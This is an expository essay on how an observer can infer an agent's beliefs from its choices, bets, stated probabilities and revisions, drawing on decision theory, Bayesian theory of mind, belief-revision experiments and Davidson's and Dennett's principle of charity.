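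Savage considered an agent choosing between *acts*. An act f yields a result f(s) in each possible state of the world s. He proved that if the agent's choices meet certain conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising

Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

where p(s) is the probability of the state and u measures how much the agent values the result. Only one set of probabilities fits the choices, provided that u is the same in every state.

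Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why this condition is a problem. Take any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero. Then

p(s) × u(f(s)) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s))

The agent's choices therefore fit the probabilities q equally well if we multiply the value of each result in state s by p(s)/q(s). Suppose p is 0.5 for both rain and dry weather, while q is 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather. The factors are 2 for rain and 2/3 for dry weather, so money has to be worth three times as much to Ann when it rains. That could be true if she needs a taxi in the rain.

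| | First account of Ann | Second account of Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of dry weather | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of £1 if it rains | 1 | 3 |
| Value of £1 if it stays dry | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value of £10 if it rains, nothing if dry | 5 | 7.5 |
| Expected value of £4 if it rains, £5 if dry | 4.5 | 6.75 |

Every option is worth 1.5 times as much on the second account as on the first, so Ann ranks the options in the same order and makes the same choices on both. No further bet of this kind can show which account is true. Savage's conditions guarantee that some account with constant values fits the choices, but not that this account is true.

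Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through an example that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she would like to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out. What money would be worth to him if she died affects how he bets:

| How he would react to her death | Value of £x to him then | His probability that the operation fails | What his bets suggest |
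|---|---|---|---|
| he would become cautious | √x | 1/2 | different answers for different prizes |
| he would renounce worldly things | −x | 1/3 | failure is less likely than an impossible event |
| nothing would matter to him | constant | 1/2 | failure has probability 0 |
| he would enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | failure has probability 1/3 |

The cautious and unworldly husbands violate Savage's conditions, so the observer can tell that something is wrong. The other two satisfy all of them, and the observer gets a precise but false answer. Baccelli concludes that when an agent's choices satisfy Savage's conditions, only one kind of conclusion about its beliefs is certain. If what happens in some event makes a difference to the agent's choices, the agent gives that event a probability above zero.

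Baccelli finds simplicity an unconvincing reason to prefer the account with constant values, since no choice could ever show that the simplification was wrong. Economists studying insurance also readily assume that the value of money varies and may depend on a person's health.

### Ways to recover the probabilities

The economist Jacques Drèze studied situations in which the agent can influence which state occurs. What Mr. Smith would pay for a better surgeon depends partly on how much he wants his wife to live, which his bets don't reveal. This approach doesn't help with Ann, who can't influence the weather. Baccelli (2019) reports that decision theorists have come to think choices reveal beliefs only when the agent has such influence. He argues that this is too strict, and that agents who don't maximise expected utility are less exposed to the problem. But he thinks the problem is still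 just as embarrassing for those who want to base beliefs on choices.

Another approach uses hypothetical choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that determine both the state and the prize. For example, Ann might imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, and say whether she would rather have an extra £1 if it rains or if it stays dry. On the first account she has no preference, but on the second she chooses to have it if it rains. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) finds that another theory with extra preferences relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

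Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. Nobody can run a lottery that decides the weather, so the observer has to ask Ann what she would choose and trust her answer. The decision theorist Robert Nau goes further and treats probabilities as something we learn from what people say. Both approaches require the observer to assume that people are sincere, which studying their actions was meant to avoid.

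Even without a solution, an observer can use an agent's bets to tell how far an input moved its beliefs. Suppose Ann again hears a forecast that divides her odds of rain by twelve. Her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:12 on the first account, and from 1:3 to 1:36 on the second. On both accounts, the value to her of £1 if it rains, relative to £1 if it stays dry, falls to a twelfth of what it was. As long as the forecast doesn't change what money is worth to her in each state, the observer can work out this factor of twelve, and so how strong she found the evidence, by comparing her bets before and after. The observer still can't tell what she believed before the forecast.

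### Assuming the goals and the decision rule

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, describe an agent by its beliefs, its preferences and its *decision strategy*, the rule by which it chooses an action. The observer looks for a combination that fits both the agent's behaviour and whatever the observer already knows about the agent. If the observer already knows the agent's goals and decision strategy, the agent's actions narrow down what it could believe.

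One such strategy is *maximin*, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. Suppose that Ann likes being dry without an umbrella best, carrying one next, and getting wet least. The observer doesn't need to know how large the differences are. The table compares maximin with an optimistic rule that looks only at the best outcome of each action:

| Weather that Ann thinks possible | Under maximin | Under the optimistic rule |
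|---|---|---|
| only rain | takes the umbrella | takes the umbrella |
| rain or dry | takes the umbrella | leaves it |
| only dry | leaves it | leaves it |

If Ann takes the umbrella after the dry forecast, an observer who assumes she follows maximin concludes that she still thinks rain is possible. That is right if her probability of rain is 0.25, although the observer can't tell that it used to be much higher. An observer who assumes she follows the optimistic rule wrongly concludes that she is certain it will rain.

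An agent's behaviour can sometimes rule out a strategy. *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) gives two conditions that an agent's choices meet exactly when an observer can model the agent as using maximin. But an agent whose choices meet both conditions may still be using a different rule. For example, Ann may take the umbrella because she has weighed the probabilities.

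Several models may fit the same behaviour. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) propose two criteria for choosing between models and show when these criteria select a single model. They also identify a class of "goal-seeking" agents that an observer can always model in this way.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can treat them as uncertain too. In *Bayesian inverse planning*, the observer assigns a starting probability to each combination of beliefs and desires, works out how likely the agent's actions would be under each one, and applies Bayes' rule. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this method in 2009 to infer goals alone, then extended it to beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011).

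Suppose the observer considers two possible beliefs for Ann and two possible losses from getting wet, and thinks all four combinations are equally likely. Carrying the umbrella still gives her a loss of 1.

| | Loss of 2 (threshold 0.5) | Loss of 20 (threshold 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rain 0.8 | takes the umbrella | takes the umbrella |
| Belief in rain 0.1 | leaves it | takes the umbrella |

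When she takes the umbrella, three combinations remain, so the observer assigns probability 2/3 to the higher belief. If the observer then learns that she would lose only 2, that probability rises to 1. If the observer instead learns that she would lose 20, it returns to 1/2, because her taking the umbrella is then no evidence about her belief. Any new evidence about her goals therefore changes what the observer should think about her beliefs.

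Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the calculation for a single action as

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after, D is its desires and A is its action. The last factor is the observer's prior. The other three describe what the agent would see in that situation, how it would revise its beliefs, and what it would then do. So the observer still assumes a revision rule, in this case Bayes' rule, and now also assumes that the agent usually chooses the action with the highest expected utility but sometimes makes a mistake.

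To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed people short animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces for them. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appeared.

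Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck, and what he had believed at the start about the hidden space. The researchers compared the average ratings with the model's predictions for 73 scenarios. They left out five others in which no rational student would have taken the path shown. They also tested three simpler models:

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
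|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| motion cues only, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model predicted beliefs less well than desires. When the researchers averaged the scenarios within seven broad types, the correlations rose to 0.91 for beliefs and 0.97 for desires. The 2011 paper reported a similar gap, with 0.76 for beliefs and 0.90 for desires, but it seems to describe the same participants, so it isn't independent confirmation. In that paper, Baker and colleagues suggested that movements often directly show what a person wants. For example, someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

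These correlations measure agreement with other observers. The animated student had no beliefs to recover, so the experiment can't show whether the people or the model would be right about a real agent. The results for beliefs also only weakly support the idea that people reason about a rational mind, since the model based on motion cues did about as well. Baker and colleagues point out that that model's predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed the finer differences.

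In a second experiment, participants were told what the agent preferred and asked to work out from its path where three food carts were. The model's predictions, based on what the agent had seen and believed, had a correlation of 0.91 with the answers of 176 people, compared with 0.61 for predictions based on motion cues alone.

Wu, Baker and colleagues, in *Joint inferences of belief and desire from facial expressions*, use an agent's reactions to events as evidence alongside its actions. These reactions may settle what the actions leave open. If Ann looks astonished when it starts to rain, she probably didn't expect it, and so probably took the umbrella because she hates getting wet. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, use joint inference of goals, beliefs and plans to model how people interpret statements about somebody's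 beliefs.

### Whether simplicity can replace assumptions about the agent

Inverse planning works only if the observer assumes roughly how the agent gets from beliefs and desires to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer can't avoid this assumption by choosing the simplest account that fits the agent's behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

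An agent's *policy*, π, is its complete pattern of behaviour. We can model the agent as a *reward function* R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* P, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and all its errors. A pair (P, R) fits the behaviour if P(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple. Applied to Ann, they are:

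- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour whatever the reward.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the most rewarding action.
- At every moment she wants not to do what she does, and her planner always picks the least rewarding action.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Given any pair that fits, a short extra program can calculate the policy and turn it into one of these three, so each of the three is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits. A sensible account of Ann, in which she wants to stay dry but makes certain mistakes, has to specify those mistakes in detail, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex.

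Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any pair (P, R) that fits, there is a pair (−P, −R), in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner pursues the opposite of what it wants. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and their programs are about the same length. So the observer can't use simplicity to determine whether Ann wants to stay dry and is good at it, or wants to get wet and is very bad at it.

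The theorems are about goals. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs only as one kind of human irrationality, all of which they put in the planner. If behaviour and simplicity don't determine the planner, they don't determine the beliefs inside it either. The same constructions can also be applied directly to beliefs. Any belief about rain fits Ann's behaviour if she ignores that belief when choosing. And with a short extra program, any account of her can be turned into one in which she believes the opposite about rain but reverses that belief before acting on it.

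The argument shows that an observer can't work out from behaviour alone how an agent chooses and what it wants, even with the help of simplicity. An observer with independent grounds for assuming these things may still be able to infer beliefs, because the assumptions rule out most of these alternatives. Booth and Nittka's observer is in a similar position, because sincerity connects the agent's beliefs to what it says, and the [ρ, c] model connects its beliefs at different times.

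Armstrong and Mindermann consider several possible solutions. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Explaining people's errors as shortcuts that were efficient in the environment where humans evolved might limit the possible planners. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people want roughly what evolution optimized for, an assumption they reject.

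They also suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only an unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice calls, and this fits two opposite accounts:

| What Alice wants | How she judges Bob's hand | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| to win money | by the probabilities of the cards | she will probably win |
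| to flatter Bob by letting him win | by his confidence | he will probably win |

If Alice were a program, the observer could check whether it calculated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to learn for a human brain. The observer could also watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards. The observer then knows what she believes, so her choice shows whether she wants to win, provided she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

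Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative*, because they include a view of what behaviour is reasonable. They infer that people share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. The food-truck experiment supports part of this, because the participants' judgements fit a model that assumes efficient action. But people who share an assumption will tend to agree even when it is false. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that people may expect others to act rationally in situations where they don't.

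## Checking the assumption that the agent revises rationally

A safe conclusion holds in every explanation of the record, but all of those explanations assume the revision rule that the observer chose. If the agent follows a different rule, a safe conclusion can be false, even when the record is complete and the agent is sensible.

### A conclusion that fails under another rule

Suppose Ann hears that it rained overnight (p) and replies that the match is off, then (p ∧ q). She then hears that it didn't rain after all, and still says that the match is off. The record is

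⟨(p, p ∧ q, ∅), (¬p, q, ∅)⟩

In the [ρ, c] model, Ann must have believed q before anyone spoke to her. If her core rules out ¬p, she already believed p, so hearing p did not change her beliefs, and the q she believed afterwards was something she already believed.

If her core allows ¬p, she accepts the second input and skips the first, which leaves her with the beliefs she would have had if she had heard only ¬p. Her initial beliefs then fall under one of three cases:

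- She believed p. Hearing p changed nothing, so she already believed q.
- She believed ¬p. Hearing only ¬p would have changed nothing, and it would have left her believing q, so she already believed q.
- She believed neither. By vacuity, she must have started with p → q to believe q on hearing p, and with ¬p → q to believe q on hearing ¬p. Together these entail q.

The safety test gives the same result. If the observer puts (⊤, ⊤, {q}) at the front of the record, the algorithm reaches a contradiction after one pass.

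Now suppose Ann follows a rule that the computer scientist Mukesh Dalal proposed in 1988. When she hears φ, she keeps only the situations in which φ is true that are closest to any situation she thought possible before. The distance between two situations is the number of letters on which they differ. Ann starts with only the belief that if it rained, the match is off (p → q).

| Time | Situations Ann thinks possible | Does she believe q? |
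|---|---|---|
| before the first input | rain and off, dry and off, dry and on | no |
| after p | rain and off | yes |
| after ¬p | dry and off | yes |

When she hears p, she already thinks "rain and off" possible, so its distance is 0 and she keeps only that possibility. When she hears ¬p, "dry and off" differs from her current view in one letter and "dry and on" in two, so she moves to "dry and off". Her record is the same, although she did not believe q at the start.

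The two rules differ on whether an agent keeps a belief after giving up the reason for it. A [ρ, c] agent that had inferred q from p would stop believing q when it gave up p. Under Dalal's rule, Ann starts from her current beliefs and changes as few facts as she can, regardless of how she came to believe them.

That is sometimes a defect. Dalal's rule depends only on the belief set, so Abe and Bob, who have the same beliefs about the Liberal Party and Ms. Smith, would have to react to the news in the same way, and both would still expect her to vote for the subsidy. The rule also satisfies success, so it can't explain why an agent rejects an input. But an observer who has seen only Ann's two replies has no reason to think she follows Booth's rule rather than Dalal's.

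The observer can still conclude that Ann initially believed p → q. If she believed ¬p, then p → q followed from that. If she didn't believe ¬p, then by vacuity she could believe q after hearing p only if she already believed p → q. This argument works for both rules, and for any other that satisfies vacuity. An observer who is unsure which rule an agent uses should therefore check which properties of the rule each conclusion depends on.

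### What a missing explanation refutes

Suppose the observer had asked Ann about the match before she heard about the rain, and she had said she didn't know. The record would then be

⟨(⊤, ⊤, {q, ¬q}), (p, p ∧ q, ∅), (¬p, q, ∅)⟩

Ann would give these replies under Dalal's rule if she started with p → q, but no starting state produces them in the [ρ, c] model. Every safe conclusion is likewise a prediction that the observer can sometimes check by asking. If it fails, the model or the record must be wrong.

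As with any record that has no explanation, the failure could be due to the rule or to an input that the observer missed. If the observer was with the agent the whole time and other agents respond in the same way, the rule is the more likely cause, but logic alone cannot establish that.

Finding an explanation is much weaker evidence. The original record has an explanation in the [ρ, c] model even though Ann did not follow that model. An observer who never finds an unexplainable record may not have asked enough questions.

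### Testing stated probabilities

If the agent reports its beliefs as probabilities, the observer can test for Bayesian updating without knowing what the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) present the test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. It relies on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something.

Let πₜ be the agent's probability for a claim at time t. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes, and *uncertainty* at time t is πₜ(1 − πₜ), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the agent is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty:

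E[Σ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²] = E[π_start(1 − π_start) − π_end(1 − π_end)]

For a single step, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁). A Bayesian's expected next belief equals her current one, so this difference averages zero.

Suppose that somebody tosses two fair coins, one after the other, and Ann reports her probability that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Ann's probabilities | Movement |
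|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 5/16 |
| heads, tails | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 5/16 |
| tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

In a 2019 working paper with the same title, Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has at most a 5 per cent chance of a movement above 2.69. Eleven swings between 0.25 and 0.75 would exceed that. But a single series of very small changes can never fail the test, because little evidence may have arrived until the end.

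They applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, so the tendency looks like a personal trait. In a large sports betting market, they found that movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

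An agent's beliefs can move too much because it overreacts to evidence or neglects its prior beliefs. They can move too little because it underreacts or holds on too firmly to a first impression. The same person may show both faults. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An observer who assumed that Ann follows Bayes' rule and inferred her trust in a source from how far her beliefs moved would therefore tend to overestimate her trust in weak sources and underestimate it in strong ones.

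### When the agent reads the evidence differently

A failed test doesn't show that the agent broke Bayes' rule. The averages in the test depend on how often each piece of evidence turns up, and the agent may be wrong about that.

Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.6. She hears one of two forecasts, a mild one that takes her to 0.5 or a severe one that takes her to 0.9. The observer knows each comes up half the time, so her revised probability will average 0.7 and she seems biased towards rain. But if she thinks the mild forecast comes up three times out of four, she expects her revised probability to average 0.6, the same as her original probability.

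| | Ann's view (3/4 mild) | Actual frequency (1/2 mild) |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief after the forecast | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average movement | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Average reduction in uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.07 |

By her own lights she passes the test. By the true frequencies she fails it, although her only mistake is about the forecaster.

Van Fraassen and Halpern defend, as a general constraint on changing one's mind, the requirement that a prior be a weighted average of the possible later opinions. The observer can't use it to tell whether Ann is a Bayesian. Bayesian updating meets the requirement, but so can other policies. If both forecasts raised her belief from 0.6, say to 0.7 and 0.9, no weighted average of these would give 0.6. She could still be a Bayesian, because she may have thought a third forecast possible that would have lowered her belief but never came up.

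Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, prove that if nothing limits how subjects understand an experiment, any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or excessive attachment to old beliefs. Bayesian updating becomes testable when the design restricts what subjects can suppose. An experimenter can do this by generating the evidence during the experiment, for example by drawing balls from an urn whose contents everybody has seen, but an observer of ordinary conversation cannot restrict what people suppose in this way.

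### How people resolve contradictions

The logical postulates don't involve frequencies, so checking whether people follow them might seem easier. *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (Elio and Pelletier, 1997) reports five experiments with students, most of them at the University of Alberta. In the first three, each problem gave students a rule, a fact and the conclusion that follows from them, though in one version of the third experiment students had to draw the conclusion themselves. Students then received new information that contradicted the conclusion. In one problem, a photography club admits non-students if it receives student fees and also charges membership dues. It does both, but its by-laws turn out to exclude non-students.

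In this problem and others like it, 82 per cent of the answers gave up the rule and kept the facts. This result is consistent with AGM, which leaves the choice to the agent. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists this as one of the theory's practical gaps, since AGM requires an order of preference among beliefs but gives little guidance on how to find one. The result is also consistent with the [ρ, c] model, because the rule came first in the problems that Elio and Pelletier print, and an agent that favours recent sentences would also have given it up. But recency can't explain why students gave up the rule more often when the problem told a science-fiction story than when it used bare symbols.

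The second experiment is a harder test of the model because it gave 43 students more ways to say they were unsure. The rule was p → q. In one version the fact was p and the news was ¬q, and in the other the fact was ¬q and the news was p.

| What students chose | Fact p, news ¬q | Fact ¬q, news p |
|---|---|---|
| keep the rule, reverse the fact | 23% | 26% |
| give up the rule, keep the fact | 35% | 12% |
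| give up the rule, unsure of the fact | 12% | 16% |
| give up the rule, reverse the fact | 14% | 2% |
| unsure of both | 16% | 44% |

If each sentence counts as a separate input, a [ρ, c] agent can give only the first two answers, because it never suspends judgement on a sentence it has heard. Those two answers account for 58 per cent of choices in one version and 38 per cent in the other. The AGM postulates are less strict, and allow an agent that meets a contradiction to keep only the new information, so it can be unsure of both the rule and the fact.

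In another problem, which bears directly on the case of the cancelled match, students learned c → h, h → m and c, which together entail m, and then learned ¬h. Under Dalal's rule, they would still believe m, because the new information contradicts only h. But 81 per cent of answers marked m as uncertain, which suggests that these students saw that m had depended on h. It made no difference whether the problem had stated m as a conclusion or left students to work it out.

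Elio and Pelletier also tested Dalal's rule against three other definitions of a minimal change. When students had two options, between 6 and 22 per cent chose the one that Dalal's rule gives. When they had four, that option was never the most popular. In one problem, students first believed that p and q were both true, then learned that at least one was false. Under Dalal's rule, they should conclude that exactly one is false, because that is the smallest change. Only 7 per cent chose this answer, while 51 per cent marked both sentences as uncertain.

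That popular answer, taken literally, leaves out the new information, because someone can be unsure about both p and q without believing that one of them is false. Elio and Pelletier suspect that students used it as shorthand. If so, an observer who recorded these answers as given would miss something the students believed.

For an observer, the most important question is what people do when an input contradicts nothing they believe. Inferring an earlier belief from a rejection depends on vacuity, the assumption that people simply add such inputs to their beliefs. Elio and Pelletier report worrying results from their earlier work. When people were told that p is true if and only if q is, and later that p is true, only about 72 per cent added q, whereas the figure can be as high as 98 per cent on standard reasoning tasks. When the first sentence instead read "both are true or both are false"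 and came with a science-fiction story, 56 per cent did not add q. They called q uncertain and regarded the original sentence as uncertain or unbelievable, although the new information was compatible with it.

Elio and Pelletier suggest that people treat information arriving over time more cautiously than premises presented together. This caution is sensible in ordinary life, where a new report often implies something the speaker hasn't mentioned, but it violates vacuity.

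Later tests have given the theory more support. Baker reports in *Human Belief Change* that surveys translating the postulates into everyday language found human reasoning consistent with three theories from AI, including belief revision. But a person can agree with a stated principle and still not apply it. The laboratory evidence also has a weakness, since Elio and Pelletier told their students what to believe. They acknowledge that accepting a sentence on instruction is not the same as believing it.

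### Whether corrections backfire

*When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, reported a well-known finding which suggested that contradicting the convictions people hold outside the laboratory could strengthen them. In 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students a mock news article in which President Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students' copies added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, about a third of those who didn't see this correction agreed that Iraq had held such weapons just before the invasion, compared with almost two-thirds of those who did.

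A *backfire effect* of this kind would badly mislead an observer. Neither the [ρ, c] model nor credibility-limited revision allows for it, and a Bayesian would react this way only if she expected the source to mislead her.

The evidence was weak from the beginning because it came from the conservatives in a small sample. In a second study with 197 students, Nyhan and Reifler found a similar effect for a claim about tax cuts, but the correction about Iraq no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole.

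Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). Their five experiments covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and they chose topics on which partisans were likely to resist correction. Participants read a misleading claim by a politician, and a randomly chosen group also read a correction based on neutral data. Everyone then said how far they agreed with the claim. No correction backfired, and people generally moved towards the facts, including facts awkward for their own side.

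This is good evidence that backfire is rare, though it doesn't show that people revise by the right amount. The two teams later worked together on fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not measurably change. An observer who looked only at their continued support would have wrongly concluded that they had rejected the corrections.

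A researcher can obtain a language model's answer and then question the model again with no trace of that answer, which is impossible with people. *ClashEval* (2024) compared models' own answers with contradictory documents. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Dharshan Kumaran, Stephen Fleming and colleagues tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all since superseded, with their first answers either visible or hidden. Models that could see their first answer became more confident in it and changed it less often. But they also gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, which departed from Bayes' rule. An observer could call the same model stubborn or compliant depending on whether it could see its earlier answer.

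### Whether beliefs can be attributed without assuming rationality

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett argued that an observer cannot find out what an agent believes without assuming that the agent is rational.

Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. Suppose a man called Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby. His behaviour fits the natural reading, that the words mean "it is raining" and he believes it, but it would fit equally well if they meant "it is dry" and he were always wrong about the weather. The interpreter can't work out what the words mean without knowing what Kurt believes, or the reverse. Davidson argued that the only solution is to assume that Kurt is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*.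 Davidson thought interpreters must adopt it, because if no charitable reading fits a creature, we have no reason to say that it has beliefs at all.

Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict behaviour. To predict a chess computer's next move, we can usually ignore its circuits and ask what a player who wanted to win would do. He called this the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. On his account, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs.

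An obvious objection is that people reason badly and we still know what they believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice. About 85 per cent of students in one of their tests thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the first can't be more likely than the second. The philosopher Stephen Stich gives the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass and gives a customer 11 cents change from a quarter instead of 13. We say that the boy made a mistake, and we still think he has beliefs about money.

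The boy may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, or have misread his own price as 14 cents, or have confused two coins. Dennett thought that in such cases there may be no precise answer to what the boy believes. But each of these explanations leaves nearly all his other beliefs intact. He knows that he is selling lemonade, that a quarter is worth more than the price, and that he owes change. We can recognise the error only because we attribute so many sensible beliefs to him. On this reply, charity requires just enough rationality to make the mistake intelligible. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a similar proposal in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), where an agent must draw some of the sound inferences available to it but need not draw them all.

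The reply seems right to me about Stich's boy, but charity needs a limit. One can defend the students by saying they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, much as Elio and Pelletier suggest that "uncertain" was shorthand. Either explanation may be true. But if the observer always reinterprets the words or the evidence until the agent seems rational, no behaviour could count against the assumption, as Shmaya and Yariv describe for Bayesian updating.

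The argument also supports less than the observer needs. It supports assuming that Ann is mostly consistent, draws obvious conclusions and usually has reasons for what she thinks. It doesn't support assuming vacuity for every input, and it gives no reason to prefer Booth's rule to Dalal's, since Ann is intelligible under either. The choice of rule determines whether the observer concludes that Ann thought the match was off before she heard about the rain.
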